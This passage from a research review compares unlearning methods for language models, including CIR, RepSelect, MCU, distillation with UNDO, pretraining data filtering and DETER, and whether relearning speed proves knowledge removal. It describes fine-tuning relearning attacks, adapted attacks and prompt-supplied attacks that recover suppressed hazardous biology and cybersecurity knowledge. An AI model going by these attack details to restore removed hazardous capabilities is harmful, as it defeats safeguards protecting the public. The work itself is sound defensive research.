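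3. Remove the average direction and the leading components from every activation and every gradient.
4. Multiply the filtered vectors together to get the weight change, and apply it.
5. Recalculate the components after each pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

If $m$ is the average activation scaled to length 1, and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the leading components, then the filtered activation is

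$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Sondej and Yang filter the gradients in the same way. They removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well. The method assumes that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to any one fact.

CIR can filter the updates from any unlearning loss. The loss that worked best resembles circuit breakers, but acts on the output of each MLP module instead of the model's combined activations. Sondej and Yang also tried directly lowering the score of the correct answer. The model could then no longer recall the answer, but could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question.

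### The test and the 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. GPT-4.1 had turned each question into short sentences stating the correct answer, and three of these per question formed the forget set. Unlearning stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. To simulate an attack, they followed Deeb and Roger's held-out design, fine-tuning the model for 100 passes on four-fifths of the facts and measuring accuracy on the rest. That left about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions for the test, so one biology answer changed accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

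The comparison methods were gradient difference and circuit breakers. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the better comparison method on biology, and 30 times on cybersecurity. These multiples are so large mainly because the other methods barely reduced accuracy. The original model gets about 64% of such biology questions right, so CIR could lower accuracy by at most 64 points, and a reduction 80 times smaller is less than one point. The comparison methods were also allowed 3% disruption, because under the 0.1% limit they lowered accuracy by no more than one point even before the attack.

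CIR also relied on training on a retain set. Without it, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, so the filter alone lowered biology accuracy only modestly in a way that lasted.

Sondej and Yang make a more general claim about disruption, based on 50 unlearning runs with the cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack never raised accuracy above the level recorded at the 0.1% mark. They conclude that unlearning done before that point survives an attack, while an attack can usually reverse unlearning done afterwards.

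They found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, as the highest threshold for which the pattern held, so the same runs can't independently test it. All 50 runs used variants of CIR, and the other methods did too little unlearning below 0.1% to show whether that unlearning would have survived.

Sondej and Yang suggest that the threshold explains why Deeb and Roger's attack was so successful, since Deeb and Roger allowed 5% disruption. But the 5% limit applied to accuracy on the retain set, and a fall in accuracy is hard to compare with a 0.1% rise in loss.

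### RepSelect

In 2026, Sondej, Yang and a third researcher published *RepSelect*, a successor to CIR. It first uses the forget set to train a small temporary add-on that makes the model express the unwanted content strongly. With the add-on active, it sums the weight gradients over the whole forget set and finds their 512 leading directions. It then discards the add-on, shrinks those directions in the summed gradient, and applies the result as a single update.

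Whereas CIR deletes the leading directions, RepSelect shrinks each in proportion to its strength. If $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $v_i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512, the filtered activation is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

A direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the weakest is unchanged. Gradients shrink in the same way.

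In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect also put a much smaller share of its weight change into the leading components of the activations on hazardous biology text than a fine-tuning attacker or older unlearning methods did. Of the weight change within the components analysed, about 6% of RepSelect's fell in the top 50, compared with 34% of the attacker's and between 33% and 41% of the older methods'. The leading components corresponded to words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and "the", while the minor ones responded to much narrower details.

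Another measurement in *RepSelect* complicates the explanation. The ten leading components accounted for 19.3% of the variation in the forget set's activations but only 4.5% of the variation in harmless biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For components ranked around 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. The leading components matter more to harmless text than the minor ones do, but they are also more characteristic of the forget set. It seems more accurate to say that RepSelect avoids changing what hazardous biology texts have in common as a subject and changes what distinguishes one fact from another.

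### How large the improvement is

The RepSelect experiments were much broader than those for CIR. They covered hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about ten famous people, and two unwanted tendencies (flattering the user and giving abusive answers about animals). The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which activates only some of its weights for each token. Unlearning stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.01, so the limit on disruption was the same for every method. The attacker then trained the model for ten passes on material separate from the test set.

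The researchers measured answer probability, the average probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer or the unwanted reply. They compared each unlearned model after the attack with the original model after the same attack. Across all 15 combinations of dataset and model, RepSelect lowered answer probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, with a median of 10.

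For example, with Llama and hazardous biology, answer probability after the attack was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect. NPO's reduction was therefore 2 points and RepSelect's was 13, a ratio of 6.5. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to NPO left answer probability at 15.6%. RepSelect's reduction is large, but the ratio reflects just as much how little NPO had done within the budget. Before the attack, NPO had lowered answer probability only from 16.0% to 13.7%.

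When the researchers raised the budget in stages to 0.3, thirty times the original, every older method still had an answer probability above 11% after the attack. RepSelect's fell to 0.5%, although at that budget the model also lost much of its general ability. At budgets up to 0.03, its MMLU score stayed within three points of the original. One caveat is that each method's settings came from a search at the original budget.

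The same experiment weakens the case for a sharp disruption threshold. As the budget grew from 0.003 to 0.3, more disruption kept producing unlearning that survived the attack. This suggests a gradual trade-off, but it doesn't directly contradict the CIR results, which used retain loss instead of KL divergence to measure disruption.

### Attackers who know the method

A defence may work only because the attacker is unprepared for it. The RepSelect paper therefore tests an attack that estimates the leading directions from its own training data and shrinks them in its updates, which concentrates the updates on the directions that RepSelect changes. On Llama, this attack raised the answer probability for hazardous biology from 1.7% to 2.3%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%. A second attack, which removed the leading 512 directions from its updates completely, also did worse than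 ordinary fine-tuning. Reducing the precision of the weights recovered almost nothing, as did fine-tuning on harmless biology text.

It isn't surprising that these adapted attacks were weaker, since ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights in any direction, while the adapted attacks excluded the directions in which training on related text has most of its effect. Deeb and Roger had checked their own test on a model with deliberately hidden facts. The researchers who adapted the attacks did not run such a check with facts hidden in the minor directions, so it is unclear whether their attacks could have found any there.

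The biology attacks were also small, with ten passes over 282 short sentences or documents. RepSelect's sentence attack trained on plain statements, whereas Deeb and Roger's attack trained on multiple-choice questions. An attacker with a large collection of biology papers would be a harder test.

### What would an ignorant model score?

The lowest scores in *RepSelect* come from few-shot prompting, where the attacker puts five solved questions before the target question. On hazardous biology, the original Llama model scored 0.517, the model unlearned with NPO scored 0.511, and the model unlearned with RepSelect scored 0.001. The paper describes these numbers as accuracy in one place and answer probability in another.

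If the scores are accuracies on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge of biology would score about 0.25. If they are answer probabilities, that baseline is harder to calculate, but it should still be above zero because answers are made of ordinary words and a model can often predict the second half of a technical term from the first. A score of 0.001 therefore suggests that unlearning suppressed the correct answer below the level expected from a model without the knowledge. Unlearning may have removed the fact and also suppressed its wording, or the suppression may be hiding what remains of the fact.

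The prompts are a weak test in any case, since they barely helped the original model, which scored 0.495 without them.

The score after fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way. An answer probability of 3.8% is far below the original 16.8%, but the researchers did not measure what a never-trained reference would score after the same fine-tuning. If the reference would score 4%, the RepSelect model behaves almost as if it had never learned the facts. If it would score 10%, the RepSelect model is still suppressing the answers, even after fine-tuning. Either result would count against the claim that relearning easily reverses unlearning, but only a match with the reference would be good evidence of removal.

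### Major and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, by a different team, develops the same idea into a method called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). The paper measures how far a model's activations moved along each principal component during unlearning, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Most of the movement was along the leading components, where relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. The activations moved less along the minor components, but relearning reversed a smaller share of that movement.

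Two theorems offer an explanation. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the original activations along component $k$. The first theorem holds that ordinary unlearning moves the activations along that component by a squared distance roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so the largest changes occur where the activations already vary most. According to the second, the share of this movement that an attacker reverses in $T$ training steps is about

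$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose an attacker trains long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a leading component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only about 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps.

Both theorems assume that the model's activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, which is only approximately true. They also assume that the attacker's text varies along the same leading components as the forget set.

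More importantly, the second theorem is about the speed of recovery, since its formula gives full recovery along every component with any variance after enough steps. The team argues separately that this would not happen in practice, because different training examples pull the weights in unrelated directions along minor components and mostly cancel out, so training on related facts cannot rebuild the missing ones. But their own interpretation of CIR, that it puts forgetting "in modes that relearning reverses slowly under a limited budget", is a claim about tamper resistance rather than removal.

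MCU removes the leading components before calculating the unlearning loss, while CIR removes them from the resulting weight update, so a method can use both.

### A partial replication of CIR

To compare MCU with earlier work, the team ran CIR themselves. They used the biology and cybersecurity questions Sondej and Yang selected, and added Deeb and Roger's dates of historical events. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B before and after a held-out relearning attack. "MLP breaking" is the loss Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, shown with and without the filter. Accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct option, and guessing scores 25%.

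| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% → 47.6% | 28.0% → 50.5% | 30.7% → 37.4% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
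| MLP breaking with both | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Each method ran until accuracy was near guessing, even if that caused much more disruption, so the comparison doesn't rely on baselines whose accuracy had barely fallen. On biology, MLP breaking without the filter raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 36%, and the attack still brought accuracy back to 58.8%. With CIR, the loss rose by only 0.1%, and accuracy after the attack was 29.7%. Because the loss function and the attack were the same, this is strong evidence that filtering the update makes unlearning last longer.

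But the benefit depends on the loss function. When combined with RMU, CIR hardly helped on biology or cybersecurity but helped a great deal on the dates, even though that run raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%. By Sondej and Yang's threshold, an attack should have reversed most of the unlearning after an increase that large.

MCU did little without CIR, even though it was derived from the theorems. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack in every column. Removing random directions or components from the middle of the ranking gave less protection than removing the leading ones. But the held-out fifth contained only about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions, so differences of a few points between the best versions mean little. On cybersecurity, CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation brought accuracy after the attack to 28.5%, lower than CIR with MCU.

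The team also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the attack facts. Gradient ascent failed completely, with accuracy on the held-out biology questions returning to 64.7%. Accuracy reached 31.8% with CIR and 28.0% with CIR and MCU. An attacker who had the original model would not need to recover anything, but the attack is a useful test of removal because it directly targets the representations that the methods changed.

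Researchers who did not develop CIR have thus replicated its main result, and they also found fairly low accuracy after attacks on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, between 30% and 42%. The replication is only partial because they reused the question sets and used a similar relearning attack. Even so, premise 3 looks false for individual facts under this kind of attack. Researchers can no longer assume that a new method will fail just because RMU or gradient difference did.

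### Masking neurons and projection matrices

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that supported the answer should lose influence. In Llama-3.2-3B, widely used methods instead mostly strengthened neurons that opposed the answer. This is further evidence that older methods hide facts, although it relies on an approximate measure of influence.

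Their method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty on the growth of opposing influence. They had models forget facts about celebrities, fine-tuned them on a tenth of those facts, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to 48% with gradient difference and 15% with SSIUU, but it was also only 18% with NPO.

The test counts only questions that the model got wrong after unlearning, and each has three options. A model guessing again at random would get about a third of them right, so a score of 15% means that the model mostly kept giving wrong answers. This is stronger evidence that its answers are stable than that it lacks the knowledge. Yang and colleagues also read the model's intermediate layers and made it choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. With SSIUU, the model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With gradient difference, it scored about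 20% in the later layers, which means it was biased against the right answer.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert a projection matrix after selected MLP layers:

$$P = I - Q^{\top}Q$$

The rows of $Q$ are directions that matter for the forget set but, at the start of training, not for the retain set. Multiplying an activation by $P$ removes its components along those directions, and no later layer can recover them. Wu and colleagues unlearned one topic in school biology from LLaMA2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on two neighbouring topics. After five passes, accuracy on the forgotten topic was 0.383, compared with about 0.506 for other methods and about 0.35 for guessing.

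But the deletion is irreversible only while the added matrices stay in place. Training changes only those matrices, so the original weights still contain everything they did before. Anyone with a copy of the model could remove the matrices and recover the original. The method may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but it does not meet the information standard.

### One fact at a time

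The evidence for CIR, RepSelect and MCU comes from unlearning lists of known facts. On WMDP, the researchers wrote the forget set from the test questions, so unlearning covered every fact in the test. Li and colleagues set a harder test for RMU, which had to generalise from a collection of biology papers to questions that were not used for unlearning. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. Experts would have to write those facts down, and the list would be dangerous to publish.

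Precise unlearning may also miss the same fact in another language. In the Paris example, the weight change for the English sentence had a similarity of 0.54 with the German version and 0.48 with the Spanish one, but only 0.16 with the Russian and 0.04 with the Portuguese. Sondej and Yang conclude that developers would have to unlearn facts in other languages too.

Tendencies are even harder to unlearn, because the representations behind them are common to many texts, and CIR treats common representations as irrelevant. RepSelect's temporary add-on helps only slightly. After fine-tuning, the unlearned Llama model assigned abusive answers about animals an average probability of 17.8% per token, slightly more than the original model did before any attack.

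These methods are better suited to privacy requests, because a person who wants a model to forget them can point to particular facts. *RepSelect* needed only 801 passages to cover ten people.

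## Distillation and data filtering as routes to removal

The methods in the previous sections all try to change weights that already hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting from those weights is itself the problem. They used the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material as an ideal target for unlearning, and checked whether matching those outputs was enough to remove the knowledge.

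### Matching the outputs of a never-trained model

In one version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to make a model forget Korean. They trained a model with 100 million parameters (weights) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. In the other version, models with 300 million parameters had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

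They then used distillation, which trains a "student" model to copy the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The teacher was the reference model, which had never been trained on Korean. One student started from the bilingual model and another from random weights. Both were trained on English and Korean text until the KL divergence between their predictions and the teacher's was close to zero. The bilingual model was then almost indistinguishable from the teacher, at least by its outputs.

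Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each step. Because this attack itself teaches Korean, they compared how fast each model improved with how fast the reference did. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the reference, while the student that started from random weights learned it at nearly the same speed. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

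The students had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the faster relearning must have come from the starting weights. This strongly supports the obfuscation verdict for methods that edit a model by training on its outputs. Gradient difference and NPO only roughly approximate the target that Lee and colleagues reached almost exactly, so tuning them better would probably not solve the problem. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports similar results for two other methods, SSD and POUR-D. Models unlearned with these methods passed tests of their outputs, but when trained on five forgotten examples, they reached 90% accuracy sooner than models retrained without the data. Models unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, did not recover within the attack budget.

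The experiment is weaker evidence about other kinds of edit. Once the outputs match, the distillation loss is almost zero, so it no longer drives changes to whatever else the weights contain. A method that acts on internal representations can keep changing the weights after that point. The student with random starting weights also limits the conclusion, because it learned to behave like the others without acquiring the hidden head start.

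### Unlearning a model and then copying it

A developer who had a model never trained on the data to be forgotten could use that model, so Lee and colleagues replaced this ideal teacher with an unlearned one. They made models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains a model to treat every next token as equally likely on forget-set text. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a new network of the same size, using the original training text.

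The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as a model retrained without the unwanted data. The method also needs far fewer labels than retraining on filtered data, which requires a developer to decide which documents to remove from the whole collection. Only the unlearning step needed labelled examples, and these amounted to less than 0.01% of the training data.

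The student can only be as good as its teacher. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems.

A teacher model can also reveal knowledge by giving correct tokens unusually low probability. Gradient difference raised the teacher's loss on Korean text from 3.5 to more than 30, whereas a model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of about 12.5. The student distilled from this teacher still relearned Korean slowly, perhaps because KL divergence puts almost no weight on differences between tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. Lee and colleagues tested only relearning, so they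 did not check whether another attack could exploit the pattern.

### Damaging the model before distilling

Training a new network from random weights costs about as much as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$w_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

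Here $N$ is a set of randomly initialized weights, $\alpha$ sets how far to move away from the unlearned model, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student is a new random network. The undamaged unlearned model is then used as the teacher. Distillation continues until the student reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has seen the whole training set once.

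More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably. The arithmetic models needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful benefit. At 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. Models treated with UNDO also withstood 500 steps of relearning better than those treated with sharpness-aware minimisation or RepNoise.

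At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which by the usual estimate takes about a third more compute. The true figure could therefore be between 80% and 107%. It is more certain that UNDO needs fewer labels.

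The noise itself is also unlikely to erase the knowledge. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the values used in the comparison with other methods, the student keeps 40% of every unlearned weight and adds noise at only 6% of its normal scale. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can work too. Shrinking destroys no information, because anyone could multiply the weights back up. Any removal must therefore happen while distillation rebuilds the damaged network.

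The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with $\alpha$ at 0.25 and no noise. It made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general performance. Damaging the model more by raising $\alpha$ was impractical, because MMLU accuracy after distillation fell from 55% in the original model to 37% with $\alpha$ at 0.35 and to 25%, the level of guessing, at 0.6.

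Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had used, and did not have the original training data. Their explanation is plausible, since the smaller models had needed a large share of their training data to recover. But the clearest successes are still confined to tiny models and to skills that are easy to separate from the rest of the training data.

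### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale and kept hazardous material out of the training data from the start. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A looser version applied the same rule to the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let some back in.

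The filtering was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even so, the models lost little general ability. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.2% after strict filtering and 44.8% after looser filtering. Using the classifier throughout training would add less than 1% to the compute.

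All the models had 6.9 billion parameters. On the full WMDP biology test, the unfiltered model scored 53% and the filtered models 40% or 41%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. This is partly because some answers can be guessed from the options. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. When O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, the filtered models scored 34% or 35%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without comparing the options, the strictly filtered model scored 24%. An unlearned model that scores 25% on the full multiple-choice test may therefore be avoiding right answers that a model without the knowledge could guess.

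For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the whole WMDP biology forget set twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two GPUs. They compared filtering with circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Before any attack, models with circuit breakers scored lower than filtered models on multiple-choice questions. Filtering withstood fine-tuning far better, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards.

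The comparison using Wikipedia text is more informative about removal. Fine-tuning on this text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This suggests that the filtered models, unlike those with circuit breakers, had little knowledge to recover.

How long the resistance lasts is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate for these attacks and did not test TAR. Rosati and colleagues also dispute how much of the resistance comes from the missing data.

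Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not. Combining filtering with circuit breakers blocked this attack, but none of the models resisted when they were fine-tuned first and then given the questions with the abstracts.

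The answers came from the prompt, so they are not evidence that filtering left knowledge in the weights. The result still matters to a developer whose model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that tendencies such as writing abusive text depend less on precise facts from a small number of documents, so filtering may be a poor way to prevent them.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

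*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during training, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step, which raised the model's loss on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

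They tested models with up to about a billion parameters by fine-tuning them on medical papers from PubMed, a biomedical research database. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. The table gives these counts in millions. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered models after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
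|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the model trained with DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as the one trained with filtering alone, and DETER added about 2% to pretraining compute. Timing seems crucial. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents, it needed only 6% more tokens than with filtering alone. When they applied gradient ascent during pretraining, the model needed more than 13 times as many, with about the same effect on general performance.

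All these numbers are small in absolute terms. The largest filtered model caught up in two or three training steps and the DETER model in about 50, which is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model caught up on PubMed text, it had not become any better at medical questions. Its loss on the answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before fine-tuning.

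DETER also actively suppressed medical answers, beyond keeping the models ignorant. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on medical answers was 1.27 above the unfiltered model's, while the DETER model's was 4.09 above it. Some of the extra fine-tuning must therefore have gone into undoing that suppression. The DETER results are good evidence that developers can increase tamper resistance during pretraining, but weak evidence that DETER removes more knowledge than filtering does.

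### Do these methods count as unlearning?

Filtering acts before the model learns the material, so it does not remove knowledge the model already has. A filtered model has never trained on the material, or has barely done so, and is mainly useful in this debate for showing how a model without the knowledge responds to attack. Most of the DETER models also had little medical knowledge to lose. Glarou and Jaggi tried a version closer to unlearning on their smallest model, leaving the medical documents in and starting suppression after 60% of pretraining. This still made the model harder to fine-tune on medicine, but suppression worked better with filtering.

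Unlearning followed by distillation more plausibly counts as removal, because it starts with a trained model and produces one that behaves much the same but relearns the forgotten skill slowly. The new network's weights are not an edited version of the old ones, but Deeb and Roger's condition for removal concerns only what can be recovered from the final weights.

A more serious objection is the cost. Distilling a model for every deletion request would be little better than retraining it. But a developer removing hazardous knowledge might have to distil only once per model, and many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by a member of Lee's team, argues that this is an excellent opportunity for a safety intervention. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it would add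 little cost, but the large model would still contain the hidden knowledge, so only the small one would be suitable for release.

If distillation counts as unlearning, the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge is too broad, because unlearning with distillation appears to have done more than hide Korean and multiplication in small models. If distillation doesn't count, the claim covers only edits to existing weights. Lee and colleagues' output-matching experiment then supports the claim for methods that train on outputs, but results such as RepSelect's are a reason to doubt that it holds for every edit.

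## Whether slow relearning shows that knowledge is gone

Much of the evidence for distillation and data filtering is that the resulting models took longer than unlearned ones to learn the unwanted material. Researchers infer from fast relearning that a model had kept the knowledge, which supports the obfuscation verdict, and from slow relearning that the knowledge was gone, which supports the newer methods. Both inferences need further evidence.

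*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) argues from fast relearning that the knowledge was still there: "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed." But the relearning attack trained the model on the secret itself, so the model could have been learning it afresh. Even the unedited model, which had memorised the secret, needed two steps. A probe still detected the secret perfectly, which is better evidence that it survived. *Lost but not erased* (2026) also uses faster relearning to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, but as a check it swaps layers between models to find where the advantage comes from.

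In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) treat slow relearning as evidence that knowledge is gone. They trained a small model on Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology updated only a few dedicated weights, then set those weights to zero. To check that this had not merely suppressed the knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. It took 350 steps to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning both the goal of unlearning and the measure of its success.

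Deeb and Roger had already objected that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would show that a fact is gone. Some unlearning methods also slow fine-tuning directly. Shilov and colleagues partly answer the objection about baselines, because a model trained without biology and related subjects also took 350 steps, but this matching speed is weaker evidence of removal than it seems.

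### Same outputs, different speeds

In their 2026 paper on tamper resistance, Rosati and colleagues prove that removing information does not guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps, because learning speed also depends on how the weights are arranged.

Training changes each weight according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the error. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 1$ it returns the input unchanged, and with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ it does exactly the same. But a small training step changes the product $ab$ by an amount proportional to

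$$a^2 + b^2$$

which is 2 for one version and about 100 for the other. At the same learning rate, the unbalanced version initially learns about 50 times as fast. Both versions contain the same information, since anyone with one of them can calculate the other.

A language model's weights can also be rescaled without changing any of its outputs. A guarantee of slow relearning based only on the information in a model would therefore have to hold for whichever equivalent version relearns fastest. Trying several learning rates, as Lee and colleagues did in their distillation experiments, can compensate for a difference in overall scale but may not compensate for an imbalance between parts of a model.

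### Information that training order conceals

Another of Rosati and colleagues' examples has a single weight, which is also the model's prediction. The weight starts at 0. One harmful training example has the label +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all the harmless examples have the label 0. With $T$ examples and step size $\eta$, a harmful example with label $Y$ that comes after $i$ others leaves the final weight at

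$$w = \eta(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}\,Y$$

Suppose there are four harmless examples and each step moves the weight halfway to the current label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the four harmless examples each halve its effect, and the weight ends at about 0.031 or −0.031. In both cases the sign of the weight reveals the label with certainty.

An attacker now fine-tunes on the harmful example with a smaller step size. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance between the prediction and the label, and the attacker stops when the prediction is within 0.1 of the label.

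| Position of the harmful example | Final weight | Information about the label | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | ±0.5 | 1 bit | 16 |
| First | ±0.031 | 1 bit | 22 |
| Never included | 0 | 0 bits | 22 |

If a model sees the harmful example first, it relearns that example as slowly as a model that never saw it, even though its weight still contains the whole answer. A test of relearning speed alone would therefore make the unlearning look perfect.

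The example assumes that the weight is stored exactly. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that rounding or noise would change how much information survives. They also trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a stream of web text and inserted a block of training on a particular task at different points. The model generally relearned the task faster when the block had come later, which fits the example. They did not measure how much information remained in those models.

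### No information and one step

Rosati and colleagues' zero-information example shows the opposite problem. The input $X$ is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number. The model outputs $aX$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$. Its output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer, and $a$ has never been trained on the harmful data. The attacker's loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

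and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model answers perfectly.

A variation outputs $abX$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one training step is again enough to recover the answer. With both weights at 0, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and training never moves the model. Both versions output 0 and neither reveals the answer, but this attack recovers it immediately from the first and never from the second.

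The model recovers quickly because the input already contains the answer, and it only has to learn to pass it on. Some skills may be like this for a model with good general abilities, but arbitrary facts are not, since a question about when an organisation began doesn't reveal the year. The example therefore undermines the inference from fast relearning, that the knowledge was still there, mainly for skills and for attacks whose training data supplies the answers.

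An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, shows both problems in a trained network. A pretrained model with no training in telling world news from business news learned to do so in 75 steps on average, whereas a network with random weights had not learned after 1,000. Models that Rosati and colleagues had trained on the task and then unlearned took 252 steps on average, longer than the pretrained model. Rescaling one of the unlearned models without changing its outputs cut its time from 280 steps to 25. The comparison with the pretrained model is imperfect because that model was also much worse at recognising the other news categories.

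### Rescaling the filtered models

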